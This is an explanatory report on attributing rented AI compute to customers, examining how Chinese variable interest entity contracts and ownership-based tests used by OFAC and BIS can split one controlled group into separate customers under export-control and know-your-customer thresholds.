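# Variable interest entities and contractual control in attributing compute to customers

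## Why compute is counted by customer, and what counts as one customer

Compute attribution means deciding which company, group or country a quantity of computing power counts toward. Several rules and proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how much computing power a single customer has, or on which country that customer comes from. Both can be hard to determine, because a large technology group can consist of hundreds of legal entities in many countries, and any one of them can sign a contract with a data center.

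"Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the machines that supply it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation. Total FLOP measures the amount of work that went into a model, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in the compute behind top models at 1.5 billion-fold over fourteen years. Few developers can afford to build data centers large enough to supply this much compute, so most rent.

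Governments have two reasons to care who rents compute. The first is safety. Training a very powerful model takes a great deal of compute, so a list of the largest customers is roughly a list of the developers a regulator would want to talk to. The second is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years it did not restrict renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency within the US Commerce Department, advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules. It repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use, in a third country, chips that it could not have imported. The agency changed course in November 2026 with its remote access rule.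 According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from evading the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

### The know-your-customer proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed scheme modelled on banking rules. Microsoft had already called for something similar. A bank must establish who its customer is, identify the people behind a corporate customer (its beneficial owners), look more closely at riskier customers and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to put similar duties on compute providers, chiefly the big cloud companies. They argued against a blanket ban on renting compute to China because a provider always knows how much each customer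 is using and can cut off access at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled.

The duties would start at a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million to train. Only a handful of customers would then face the full checks, which include proof of incorporation, the names of directors, the identity and nationality of beneficial owners, and the purpose of the work. Providers could give everyone else a light identity check. This divides customers into compute tiers based on how much compute they use.

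The provider would tally each customer's operations, which it can calculate from the chip-hours it bills. Egan and Heim suggest that it set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks. They expected few borderline cases, because training a frontier model takes orders of magnitude more compute than ordinary business use. That seems right for a customer that buys under one name, but if a group buys under five, each of the five may fall well below the threshold. In banking, splitting transactions to stay under a reporting threshold is called structuring. When US law made banks report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began breaking large sums into smaller ones, and Congress made the practice a crime.

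### What a provider knows about its customer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for the provider, which would secure the models on its machines, keep records, verify what customers tell it, and enforce rules by refusing service. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding. The paper also proposes covering technology companies that train models in their own data centers, so that a company could not avoid the scheme by saying it was not a customer.

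How well this can work depends on what providers can observe, which Heim and colleagues studied through privacy policies and interviews with six providers. To bill a customer, a provider has to know which chips the customer rented, how many and for how long, and the customer can hardly tamper with those figures. Power consumption and network traffic can often help the provider tell the training of a model from everyday use. Researchers have built classifiers that sort AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy, though mostly on workloads they had run themselves. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when an error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Providers normally design their services so that they cannot inspect a customer's code or data.

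The provider holds a customer's name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses and perhaps an identity document, much of which the customer can fake fairly easily. The amount of compute a customer uses is hard to falsify, so most attribution errors are likely to come from misidentifying the customer. For the few very large customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the financial sector's "enhanced due diligence", which can go as far as commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer.

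A customer can also spread its work over several providers, so that none of them sees the total. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information, as far as antitrust law allows. They mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This would identify a company that rents from two providers under the same name, but it would not link two companies with different names unless someone had already decided that they were one customer.

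### Measuring compute in TPP

Egan and Heim's threshold counts operations performed over time. US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which describes how fast a chip can work:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A chip that performs 150 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 150 × 16 = 2,400. This conversion appears in Chiao (2023), *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, an engineer's guide to chip specifications. Many chips work at several bit lengths. Under the technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the TPP of such a chip is the highest result across those lengths, excluding the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

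Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-center chip, has a TPP of 15,840. The figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, by way of *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The older H100 has the same processing performance, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, because the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. The TPP of separate chips adds up. The remote access rule has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, in one data center or across several linked ones, as a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains. In H100s, that comes to:

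12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

So it takes 758 H100s to go over the line. It takes 5,068 H20s, which are slower chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, each with a TPP of 2,368.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of the leading laboratories. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for training runs. At full theoretical speed, which real workloads do not reach, 758 H100s would need about 154 days to perform that many operations. TPP does not account for how long the chips are used, so a customer who rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, while one who rents 700 all year does not.

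An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had a much higher tier. Under one of its license exceptions, exporters had to send the government a certification in advance if a shipment exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. That is about 16,000 H100s. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

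### The grouping question and the country question

Adding up a customer's TPP is easy after settling the grouping question, which is whether two legal entities count as one customer. Suppose a rule requires closer checks on any customer above 12,000,000 TPP, and companies A and B each rent 500 H100s. Each company has 7,920,000 TPP, so neither faces the closer checks on its own. If A and B count as one customer, their total is 15,840,000 TPP and the checks apply to both.

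Some existing law already adds together the computing power of related companies. A US programme for pre-approved data-center operators lets some of them place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside certain countries, according to the text CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026. The total includes chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". It could be argued either way whether that wording also covers a sister company under the same parent.

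The country question is which country a customer belongs to, regardless of where the entity that signs the contract is located. Suppose company C, registered in Malaysia, rents 800 H100s, and company D, headquartered in Beijing, owns all of C and rents nothing itself. The total is 800 chips whether or not C and D are counted together, so the only remaining question is whether those chips count toward Malaysia or China.

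Since November 2023, the United States has based its controls on chip exports on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this rule in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). The Bureau has begun to treat rented access similarly. Since January 2026, it has required exporters who want case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China to list remote users who are in China or a few other countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

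A provider may know that C is Chinese and still miss that another Malaysian tenant has the same parent. It may also correctly identify two entities as one group but assign that group to the wrong country.

### Ownership and control

Both questions depend on what links one company to another. Lawyers call two companies affiliates when their link is close enough for the law to treat them together, and laws differ on how close that is. A common threshold is ownership of half the shares. As Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes, the US Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on companies named on certain government lists to foreign companies in which they own 50 percent or more. The government has since suspended the rule.

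Ownership and control usually go together, but they can be separated. If a father registers a car in his own name but his daughter keeps the keys, pays the running costs and decides where it goes, he is the registered owner but she controls the car. The same can happen with companies. Shares normally carry votes and a claim on profits, but a shareholder can sign both away by contract and remain the registered owner. A shareholder with only 30 percent of the shares may also control a company if the other 70 percent belongs to thousands of small investors who rarely vote.

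An ownership test links two entities only when one holds a set share of the other's equity. Its advantage is that two clerks reading the percentage off a document will get the same answer. A control test links two entities when one can direct the other's important decisions by any means, including contracts, so somebody has to read those contracts and judge whether they give control. Egan and Heim left room for both tests, since the US definition of a beneficial owner they cite covers people with "substantial control" as well as holders of 25 percent.

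Many Chinese technology groups run their licensed businesses through an operating company called a variable interest entity, or Chinese VIE. Chinese nationals or firms formally own its shares, but contracts give control and profits to another company, usually listed abroad, that holds no shares in it. A provider that looks only at shareholdings will treat the two companies as unrelated, count their compute separately, and perhaps assign them to different countries.

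## How a Chinese variable interest entity is controlled by contract

Chinese companies use VIEs to raise money from foreign investors in industries where China limits foreign ownership. The web portal Sina pioneered the arrangement for its American listing in 2000, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026), and Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Meituan later used it.

### Limits on foreign ownership

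The main restriction for technology companies concerns value-added telecommunications, a legal category that covers most commercial internet services. A company needs one licence in this category to run a commercial website or app that supplies information, and another to sell data-center services, which include cloud computing under China's catalogue of telecom services. Foreign investors generally may not own more than 50 percent of a company that provides value-added telecom services, according to Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2026 (*Overseas Regulatory Announcement*, 2026). E-commerce, call centers and a few other services are exempt from the cap.

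A company registered in the Cayman Islands counts as foreign under these rules, even if its founders, managers and customers are all Chinese. It could own at most half of a licensed business and would need a Chinese partner to own the rest. Contracts let it control the whole business without owning any shares in it.

A 2006 notice from China's telecom ministry forbids licence holders to lease or sell their licences to foreign investors, or to provide such investors with sites or facilities for running a telecom business in China. It also requires each licence holder to have the facilities its approved business needs. A group therefore can't use the VIE only to hold a licence, and has a reason to put at least some servers in it.

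China has loosened its limits on foreign investment. Its negative list, which sets out the fields where foreign investment is barred or restricted, was down to 29 items in March 2026. Officials promised further cuts by 2030 in sectors including telecommunications and the internet, according to MLex's *China to further cut foreign investment negative list in 2026-2030 plan* (2026). Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen have begun trials that remove the foreign equity cap on data-center services. By June 2026 the ministry had approved 166 foreign-invested companies under these trials, and Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026) reports that they may operate throughout China. A separate programme for opening up services, including telecoms, expanded to nine more cities in April 2025, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National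 Security Review*.

In principle, a foreign-owned company in one of the four trial areas can now get a data-center licence without a VIE. That weakens the original reason for using one, but it doesn't undo the contracts that existing groups have signed.

### From the listed parent to the nominee shareholders

The top company in a typical group is the listed parent, often a Cayman Islands company, whose shares trade in New York or Hong Kong. It owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a subsidiary in mainland China called the wholly foreign-owned enterprise (WFOE). Each link is an ordinary shareholding, usually of 100 percent.

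The listed parent's chain of shareholdings ends at the WFOE. The Chinese VIE belongs to its nominee shareholders, and only contracts connect it to the WFOE. Someone tracing share ownership will therefore find no link between the listed parent and the VIE, whichever of the two they start from.

The nominees are usually founders, managers or trusted employees. According to the *Registration Statement* that Jinxin Technology filed for an American listing, its nominees are also shareholders of the listed parent. This gives them a financial reason to cooperate, since a dispute that hurt the group would reduce the value of their shares.

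Alibaba's VIEs used to follow the simple pattern, in which individuals hold the shares directly, but most now have extra layers of ownership. A Chinese company holds the VIE, and two Chinese partnerships each own half of that company, directly or indirectly. Both partnerships have the same partners, a group of Alibaba managers and members of the Alibaba Partnership, which is a body of senior figures with the right to nominate directors. Everyone in this group must be a Chinese citizen.

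Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., the VIE in the group's cloud business, has four such people as its ultimate owners. The same four ultimately own the VIEs for Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's main shopping sites, while a different four ultimately own another VIE, Zhejiang Diantao. A provider that traced all the shares to these people might notice that the cloud company and the two shopping companies have owners in common, but it would find no shareholding that led to Alibaba Group Holding, the listed parent.

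### The contracts

Six documents commonly bind a VIE to a WFOE. Alibaba's report describes five of them. The sixth, the spousal consent, is common where individuals hold the VIE's shares.

**Loan.** The WFOE lends the nominees money to fund the VIE, so they put in little or no money of their own, and the WFOE pays for shares it doesn't own. Alibaba's nominees, for example, may spend their loans only on acquiring the VIE or on business activities that the lending subsidiary has agreed to.

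Under the **voting proxy**, each nominee irrevocably authorises the WFOE's chosen representative to exercise the nominee's rights as a shareholder, including the rights to vote and to appoint directors. The WFOE therefore decides who runs the company. This is probably the most informative contract for the grouping question, because whoever picks the directors can also decide how much compute the VIE rents and what it trains.

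Under the **exclusive services agreement**, the WFOE becomes the VIE's only supplier of certain services, such as technical support, and charges a fee for them. Alibaba says that its subsidiaries propose the fee, within the limits of Chinese law, and that it transfers substantially all of the VIE's profit to them. This leaves the nominee almost nothing to collect as a dividend.

Alibaba's accounts show the effect. In the year to March 2026 its major VIEs had revenue of 133.4 billion yuan, counting sales to other Alibaba companies, and costs of 133.6 billion yuan, so they made a small operating loss. Those costs included 21.5 billion yuan in service fees to the subsidiaries that control them:

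−0.2 + 21.5 = 21.3 billion yuan

Without the fee, the VIEs would have made an operating profit of about 21.3 billion yuan. The fee has grown quickly, from 11.7 billion yuan two years earlier.

In its common form, the **call option** lets the WFOE, or someone it names, buy the nominee's shares at any time at the lowest price Chinese law allows. The nominee can't sell to anyone else and doesn't gain if the shares rise in value. Alibaba's newer version achieves the same thing through the VIE's capital. Alibaba's subsidiary can require the VIE to reduce its registered capital, which shrinks the existing owners' stake, and has the exclusive right to subscribe for any new capital. While the foreign ownership cap applies, a WFOE can't use an option to take over all the shares itself, but it can use one to replace a nominee who leaves the company.

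**Share pledge.** The nominees pledge all their shares to the WFOE as security for the loan and for their promises under the other contracts. If a nominee breaks one of those promises, the WFOE can have the shares sold or auctioned and take what it is owed from the proceeds before other creditors. It also has a claim against the nominee personally.

**Spousal consent.** Shares that a nominee acquires during a marriage may be joint property, so a divorce or death could pass them to someone who has not signed the contracts. The nominee's spouse therefore accepts the contracts in writing and gives up any claim to the shares. Alibaba's layers of companies and partnerships also reduce this risk, because shares owned by a company are not divided in a divorce or inherited.

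Together, the contracts leave the nominee with only registered ownership and several obligations. Alibaba warns that the contracts may give it less effective control than ownership would, because it would have to enforce them under Chinese law. But as long as everyone complies, the WFOE can direct the VIE much as it would a subsidiary. Under US accounting rules, this ability is a reason for the listed parent to include the VIE in its consolidated accounts.

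### What Alibaba keeps in its VIEs

A VIE matters for compute attribution only to the extent that it holds chips, rents them or sells access to them. Alibaba publishes separate figures for its major VIEs, which account for most of the revenue and assets of all its VIEs. According to these figures, the major VIEs are a modest part of the group but are growing fast in the category that includes servers.

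| Major VIEs as a share of the Alibaba group | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from outside customers | 98.4 of 996.3 billion yuan (9.9%) | 119.6 of 1,023.7 billion yuan (11.7%) |
| Total assets | 145.1 of 1,804.2 billion yuan (8.0%) | 175.8 of 1,909.6 billion yuan (9.2%) |
| Property, equipment and intangible assets | 18.4 of 224.3 billion yuan (8.2%) | 43.9 of 299.7 billion yuan (14.7%) |

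The asset figures slightly overstate the VIEs' share of the group's assets, because they include debts that other Alibaba companies owed the VIEs (41.9 billion yuan in 2026), which cancel out in the group's accounts. Without these debts, the share is about 7 percent.

The property and equipment line needs no such correction and is the closest to compute. The VIEs' holdings in this category more than doubled in a year, rising by 25.6 billion yuan. The whole group's holdings rose by 75.4 billion, so the VIEs accounted for about a third of the growth. The category also includes buildings and intangible assets such as licences, and Alibaba does not say how much of the increase was servers. But Alibaba was investing heavily in AI infrastructure at the time, and the telecom ministry expects a licensed cloud company to have its own facilities, so servers were probably a large part of the increase.

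Even so, about 85 percent of the group's property, equipment and intangible assets was outside the major VIEs. Alibaba says its subsidiaries hold the significant majority of its assets and operations and directly earn most of its revenue. An ownership test would find most of the group but miss a part that includes a large cloud provider.

The nominees' shares also account for very little of the VIEs' financing. In March 2026 the major VIEs had assets of 175.8 billion yuan and liabilities of 174.5 billion, which left about 1.3 billion yuan for shareholders, or 0.7 percent of the assets. They owed 104.7 billion yuan of the liabilities to other Alibaba companies, which had thus financed about 60 percent of the VIEs' assets. An ownership test relies on the nominees' shares, even though in this case they carry neither the votes nor the profits.

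Customers of the cloud business can deal directly with a VIE. The AI developer MiniMax buys its Alibaba cloud services from Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., which is a VIE. It spent $58.3 million there in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $10 million in all of 2024, and has capped this spending at $115 million for 2026. Because the VIE is the compute provider in this case, a rule that gives duties to providers would have to cover it as well as the listed parent.

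### GDS, which rents out the building

GDS Holdings is a listed Cayman Islands company that runs data centers in China. According to its *Form 20-F* for 2024, its Chinese operating companies are owned through a Shanghai company that it calls Management HoldCo. Management HoldCo owns GDS Beijing and GDS Shanghai outright, and GDS Beijing owns GDS Suzhou. In March 2025, Management HoldCo's five shareholders were four serving executives, including the general counsel and the head of sales, and a former senior vice president. GDS Holdings' board had designated all five.

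Dividing the shares among several managers makes the structure less dependent on any one of them. It also means that the share register lists five people whom a foreign cloud provider would not recognize unless it compared their names with a list of GDS executives.

A data-center operator raises a different attribution problem from a cloud company, because the operator may not own the computers. GDS provides floor space, power and cooling, and its customers, mainly large cloud providers and internet companies, install their own systems. The licence, the building and the chips can therefore belong to three unrelated parties. The building may also have an owner other than GDS. In 2025 GDS put the companies that held one cluster of data centers into an investment scheme. Institutional investors bought 70 percent of the scheme and GDS kept 30 percent.

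The party that signs the contract may not be the user either. GDS distinguishes between its end users and the "contracting customers" that sign its sales agreements. Some contracting customers are intermediaries that sign at the end user's request. A rule that attributed capacity to the signatory would then attribute it to the intermediary, whether or not any party had a VIE.

### AI developers with and without the structure

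MiniMax, a developer of language and video models with its main operations in Shanghai, had a VIE until 2025. Its Cayman Islands parent used contracts to control the VIE, Shanghai MiniMax, which operated some of the group's apps and websites. The registered shareholders of Shanghai MiniMax were the founder, Yan Junjie, and an employee.

MiniMax dismantled the structure before listing in Hong Kong. In May 2025 a wholly owned subsidiary bought all the shares of Shanghai MiniMax for 9.9 million yuan, and in June the parties ended the contracts. Shanghai MiniMax gave up its internet licence, which had been the obstacle to full foreign ownership. It also transferred two domain names and two software copyrights to two new companies, which obtained the necessary licences. All six of MiniMax's major operating companies are now wholly owned subsidiaries, so an ownership test would group them correctly.

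The two licensed companies are outside the group. Yan, MiniMax's founder, owns 99 percent of one, which owns all of the other. They supply MiniMax with website maintenance, marketing and similar services at cost plus a margin, and those costs can include cloud services. An ownership test that starts from MiniMax's parent does not cover the two companies, although Yan controls them.

This probably matters little for counting compute. MiniMax paid the two companies only $27,225 up to September 2025, and its ceiling for 2026 is $4 million, compared with the $115 million for Alibaba's cloud services. MiniMax has kept the models and most of the compute inside the group and moved a small licensed activity out of it. Other companies could make the same split, so even a company without VIE contracts may have related companies that don't appear in its chart of subsidiaries.

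Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, kept its VIE for longer. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, held about 79 percent of the company in China, while investors including Alibaba and Tencent had invested more than $2.2 billion offshore, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026). The Chinese share register therefore showed Yang as the majority owner and did not show the outside investors. Moonshot had sought permission to keep its VIE, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). But in May 2026 it told shareholders that it would begin dismantling its offshore structure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

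StepFun, another developer, has done the same. On April 3, 2026, it converted its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company, the form it needs to sell shares directly. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* reports that China's securities regulator had already told some companies to unwind their offshore parents. The regulator is steering companies toward H-shares, which are Hong Kong-traded shares of mainland Chinese companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*.

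The regulator denies that it has banned VIEs, but they have become rare among new listings. Only 28 of the 470 overseas listings it cleared under its 2023 rules (about 6 percent) involved one. Caixin puts the approval time at 475 days for those companies, compared with 252 or fewer for others. Unwinding a VIE can also delay a listing by six to twelve months. Some AI developers will be in transition between structures for a while, so a provider that checked a customer's structure one year could find a different one the next.

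These figures describe companies going public now. The large platforms that listed years ago still have their VIEs, and companies like Alibaba have far more compute than most newcomers.

### Where the overseas subsidiaries sit

Export controls mostly concern compute outside China, so it matters which part of a group owns the foreign subsidiaries that might rent that compute. In all three groups above, the listed parent, not the VIE, has held the foreign business through shares.

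MiniMax's two main Singapore companies, which operate its products and developer platform, are wholly owned subsidiaries of the Cayman parent. Alibaba's annual report lists Lazada, a Singapore-based shopping business, as a consolidated subsidiary. The report's definitions of Youku and Ele.me, two of Alibaba's Chinese businesses, include VIEs, while its definition of Lazada mentions none. GDS held its business outside mainland China through another Cayman company, now named DayOne.

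Three groups are a small sample, but the layout makes sense for others too. China's ownership caps do not apply in Singapore or Malaysia, so a group does not need nominees there. Foreign investors' money also arrives at the offshore parent, which can send it straight to a foreign subsidiary. If the VIE owned that subsidiary, the money would have to enter China and then leave under Chinese controls on outbound investment.

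GDS's stake in DayOne fell to about 35.6 percent at the end of 2024, and GDS stopped consolidating the company. By April 2026, GDS was describing DayOne as an independent platform headquartered in Singapore. A 50 percent ownership test no longer connects the two companies because GDS's shareholding fell, rather than because of a VIE structure.

An ownership test can add together the compute of foreign subsidiaries under the listed parent, but it leaves out the VIE's own compute. Suppose a group's Singapore subsidiary rents 600 H100s (9,504,000 TPP) and its Chinese VIE rents another 300 abroad (4,752,000 TPP). Their total of 14,256,000 TPP is over a threshold of 12,000,000, but neither faces closer checks because no shareholding connects them.

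In the usual layout, the Singapore subsidiary's shares lead up to a Cayman Islands company with shareholders all over the world. If the VIE owned the subsidiary instead, the same test would add the two together and reach the right total. The shares would also lead up to Chinese nominees, which would make the country question easier to answer.

The gap is therefore small when a group rents all its foreign compute through subsidiaries of the listed parent, and larger when the VIE signs some of the contracts itself. It is also larger under a rule that counts machines inside China, because a VIE like Alibaba Cloud Computing may own many of them. Companies that move to a direct Chinese listing close the gap, because the Chinese company then becomes the parent of the whole group, including any foreign subsidiaries it keeps.

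## Ownership tests and the link they miss

The 50 percent ownership test comes from US sanctions law. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, keeps a list of "blocked persons", the people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. A New York bank that holds a blocked person's money, for example, may not pay it out and must report it to OFAC within ten business days. A blocked person could get around the list by setting up a new company, so OFAC also treats any company as blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, even if the company itself isn't listed.

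### How OFAC traces ownership

OFAC's FAQs on *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)* set the ownership threshold for blocking a company at 50 percent or more. Under FAQ 399, OFAC adds together the stakes of all blocked persons, even if it sanctioned them under different programmes. A company is therefore blocked if one blocked person owns 25 percent of it and another owns a further 25 percent.

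Ownership can also run through other companies, and FAQ 401 gives five examples of how to trace it. Tracing starts at the top of the chain and proceeds one company at a time. If blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of a company, that company becomes a blocked person too, and everything it owns counts in full. If they own less, none of its holdings count. The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a "light switch" in *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025).

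Suppose blocked person X owns 50 percent of company P, and P owns 50 percent of company Q. P is blocked, so its entire stake in Q counts and Q is blocked too, although X's economic share of Q is only 25 percent. Now suppose X owns 50 percent of P and 25 percent of Q, and P and Q each own 25 percent of company R. Only P's stake in R counts, because Q is not blocked, so R is not blocked either.

The same method can leave out a large stake. In an example from Davis Polk, X owns 49 percent of P and 40 percent of Q, and P owns the other 60 percent of Q. X's economic share of Q is:

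0.49 × 60 + 40 = 69.4 percent

P is one point short of the threshold, so the test does not count its 60 percent. It counts only X's direct 40 percent, so Q is not blocked. An ownership test can therefore miss a majority economic interest even when all the links are ordinary shares.

Companies that blocked persons control but do not own are not automatically blocked, because OFAC's rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control" (FAQ 398). OFAC can still add such a company to its list by name, and it urges caution in the meantime. For instance, under FAQ 400, Americans may not enter into a contract that a blocked individual signs, even if that person signs for a company that is not blocked.

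Blocked persons can also avoid the rule by selling enough of a company to bring their combined stake below 50 percent. Under FAQ 402, the company is then no longer automatically blocked, provided the sale takes place entirely outside US jurisdiction. OFAC expects anyone dealing with the company to check that the sale was genuine.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps its own Entity List of foreign parties to which exporters may not send certain American goods without a licence. Before September 2025, a listing did not extend to a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries. Landon Heid, then the nominee for a senior post at BIS, complained to senators in April 2025 that a listed company could import goods through a Malaysian subsidiary because the government had not listed the subsidiary. *Warning*, a client note from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun,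 reports his remarks and counts 1,089 Chinese companies on the Entity List in August 2025.

BIS published the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), effective September 29, 2025. BIS adapted OFAC's 2014 guidance and copied OFAC's threshold, its method of adding stakes together, and its treatment of indirect ownership. It reasoned that exporters could reuse the ownership checks they already ran for sanctions. In one of its examples, two listed companies own 35 percent and 15 percent of a third. Their stakes add up to 50 percent, so the restrictions extend to the third company, and also to a fourth because the third owns half of it.

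BIS's version of the ownership test adds together stakes held by parties on three different lists. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner subject to them has the smaller stake. WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* points out that exporters must therefore identify even trivial stakes. The rule covers only foreign companies. BIS explains that its requirements focus on the risk that an affiliate will pass goods to its listed owner and, unlike OFAC's, "are not focused on property".

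The rule requires exporters to find out who owns the companies they deal with. Under Red Flag 29, which BIS added to its know-your-customer guidance, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign company must find out how large the stake is. If it can't, it must get a licence unless an exception applies, and explain in the application what it did to find out. Liability is strict, so BIS can penalise even exporters who did not know of a listed owner. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* criticises BIS for not saying how much checking it expects when nothing looks wrong.

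BIS expected the rule to lead to 245 more licence applications a year. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) estimates that the rule covered thousands of additional companies, and perhaps tens of thousands. Both figures could be right if most exporters would rather drop a customer than apply for a licence, and Gibson Dunn expected many to drop customers. The firm also warns that China's public company registry is fragmented and incomplete, and that commercial databases rely on the same filings. But better records would not help with a Chinese VIE, because even an accurate entry would name only the nominee shareholders.

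According to Gibson Dunn, BIS left control out of the test because control is harder to measure than ownership. That concern is reasonable when liability is strict, since an exporter can check a percentage more reliably than it can judge who really runs a company. BIS still treats "overlapping board membership or other indicia of control" as a red flag. If a listed party owns 50 percent of a customer, the exporter needs whatever licence it would need to sell to that party. If there are only signs of control, the exporter must investigate whether the goods will reach the listed party, and can proceed without a licence if it is satisfied that they won't and no other restriction applies.

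The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. BIS has put off considering the public comments on the rule until a later rulemaking, so the text could still change.

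### Two customers where there is one

OFAC and BIS use ownership to decide whether a restriction passes from an owner to a company. A rule that counts compute needs a slightly different test, which would treat two companies as one customer if one owned at least half of the other or the same owner held at least half of both. The method of tracing ownership chains could stay the same.

In a hypothetical group run by a Chinese founder, A, the listed parent, L, owns a WFOE, W, and a Singapore company, S. A and a colleague, B, are the nominee shareholders of a Chinese VIE, V, which owns a Malaysian company, T. W has the usual contracts with V and both nominees, so it chooses V's directors and receives V's profits.

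| Company | Registered in | Owners | H100s rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Cayman Islands | A 8%, public investors 92% | 0 |
| W | China | L 100% | 0 |
| S | Singapore | L 100% | 500 |
| V | China | A 60%, B 40% | 0 |
| T | Malaysia | V 100% | 500 |

A has 8 percent of L's shares but 52 percent of its votes. Founders often arrange this by holding a special class of shares. Here each of A's shares would need about 12.5 votes if each public share has one.

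Suppose a provider must closely check any customer with at least 12,000,000 TPP, and uses the ownership test to decide which entities count as one customer. L owns all of S, so the provider groups them together. L also owns W, but W has no shares in V, so the chain ends there. A owns 60 percent of V, which owns all of T, so the provider groups V and T with A. A owns only 8 percent of L, far below half, so L and S stay outside A's group. No owner has half of both S and T, so the provider counts two customers with 7,920,000 TPP each, about a third below the threshold.

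But L's management can direct S through its shares and T through W's contracts, so the same management can use 1,000 H100s, or 15,840,000 TPP, about a third above the threshold. The provider handled the documents correctly and would get the same result even with perfect information about every shareholding.

By keeping each side just under the threshold, this group could rent 1,514 H100s without closer checks, twice as many as a company with a single chain of shareholdings could. A group with several VIEs could rent more if no owner held half of more than one of them.

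The test can also split a single group's chips between two countries. T's shares lead to a founder in China, while S's lead to a Cayman Islands company in which nobody owns half of the shares. A provider might therefore count half of the chips as Chinese and half as Caymanian. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule instead uses the headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent.

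A lower threshold would help little. BIS asked for comments on whether 50 percent was too high for the Affiliates Rule, but L owns no part of V, so no threshold above zero would link them directly. A threshold of 8 percent would link S and T through A, but it would also link many unrelated companies, because a large investment fund can easily own 8 percent of several competitors.

### Restricting L or V

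Suppose the United States puts L on the Entity List, and S and T each want to buy 500 H100s. (They are buying rather than renting because the Affiliates Rule applies to exports.) If the rule were in force, an exporter would need the same licence to sell to S as to sell to L. The rule would not extend this requirement to T, because L owns no shares in V or T. Red Flag 29 would not apply to T either, because it depends on the exporter knowing that a listed party is one of the owners.

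The exporter would still have to take the general warning about signs of control seriously. If it learned of the contracts, it would need to check whether T was going to pass the chips to L. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) warns that any company acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed party is probably breaking the law, whoever owns it. But T might install the chips in its own data center and use them for its own work, under directors who answer to V and therefore to W. T would then be hard to call a front, although L's management would still decide what the chips were used for.

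The gap therefore remains when L is restricted. It is wider during the suspension, because listing L does not automatically cover even S, which L owns outright.

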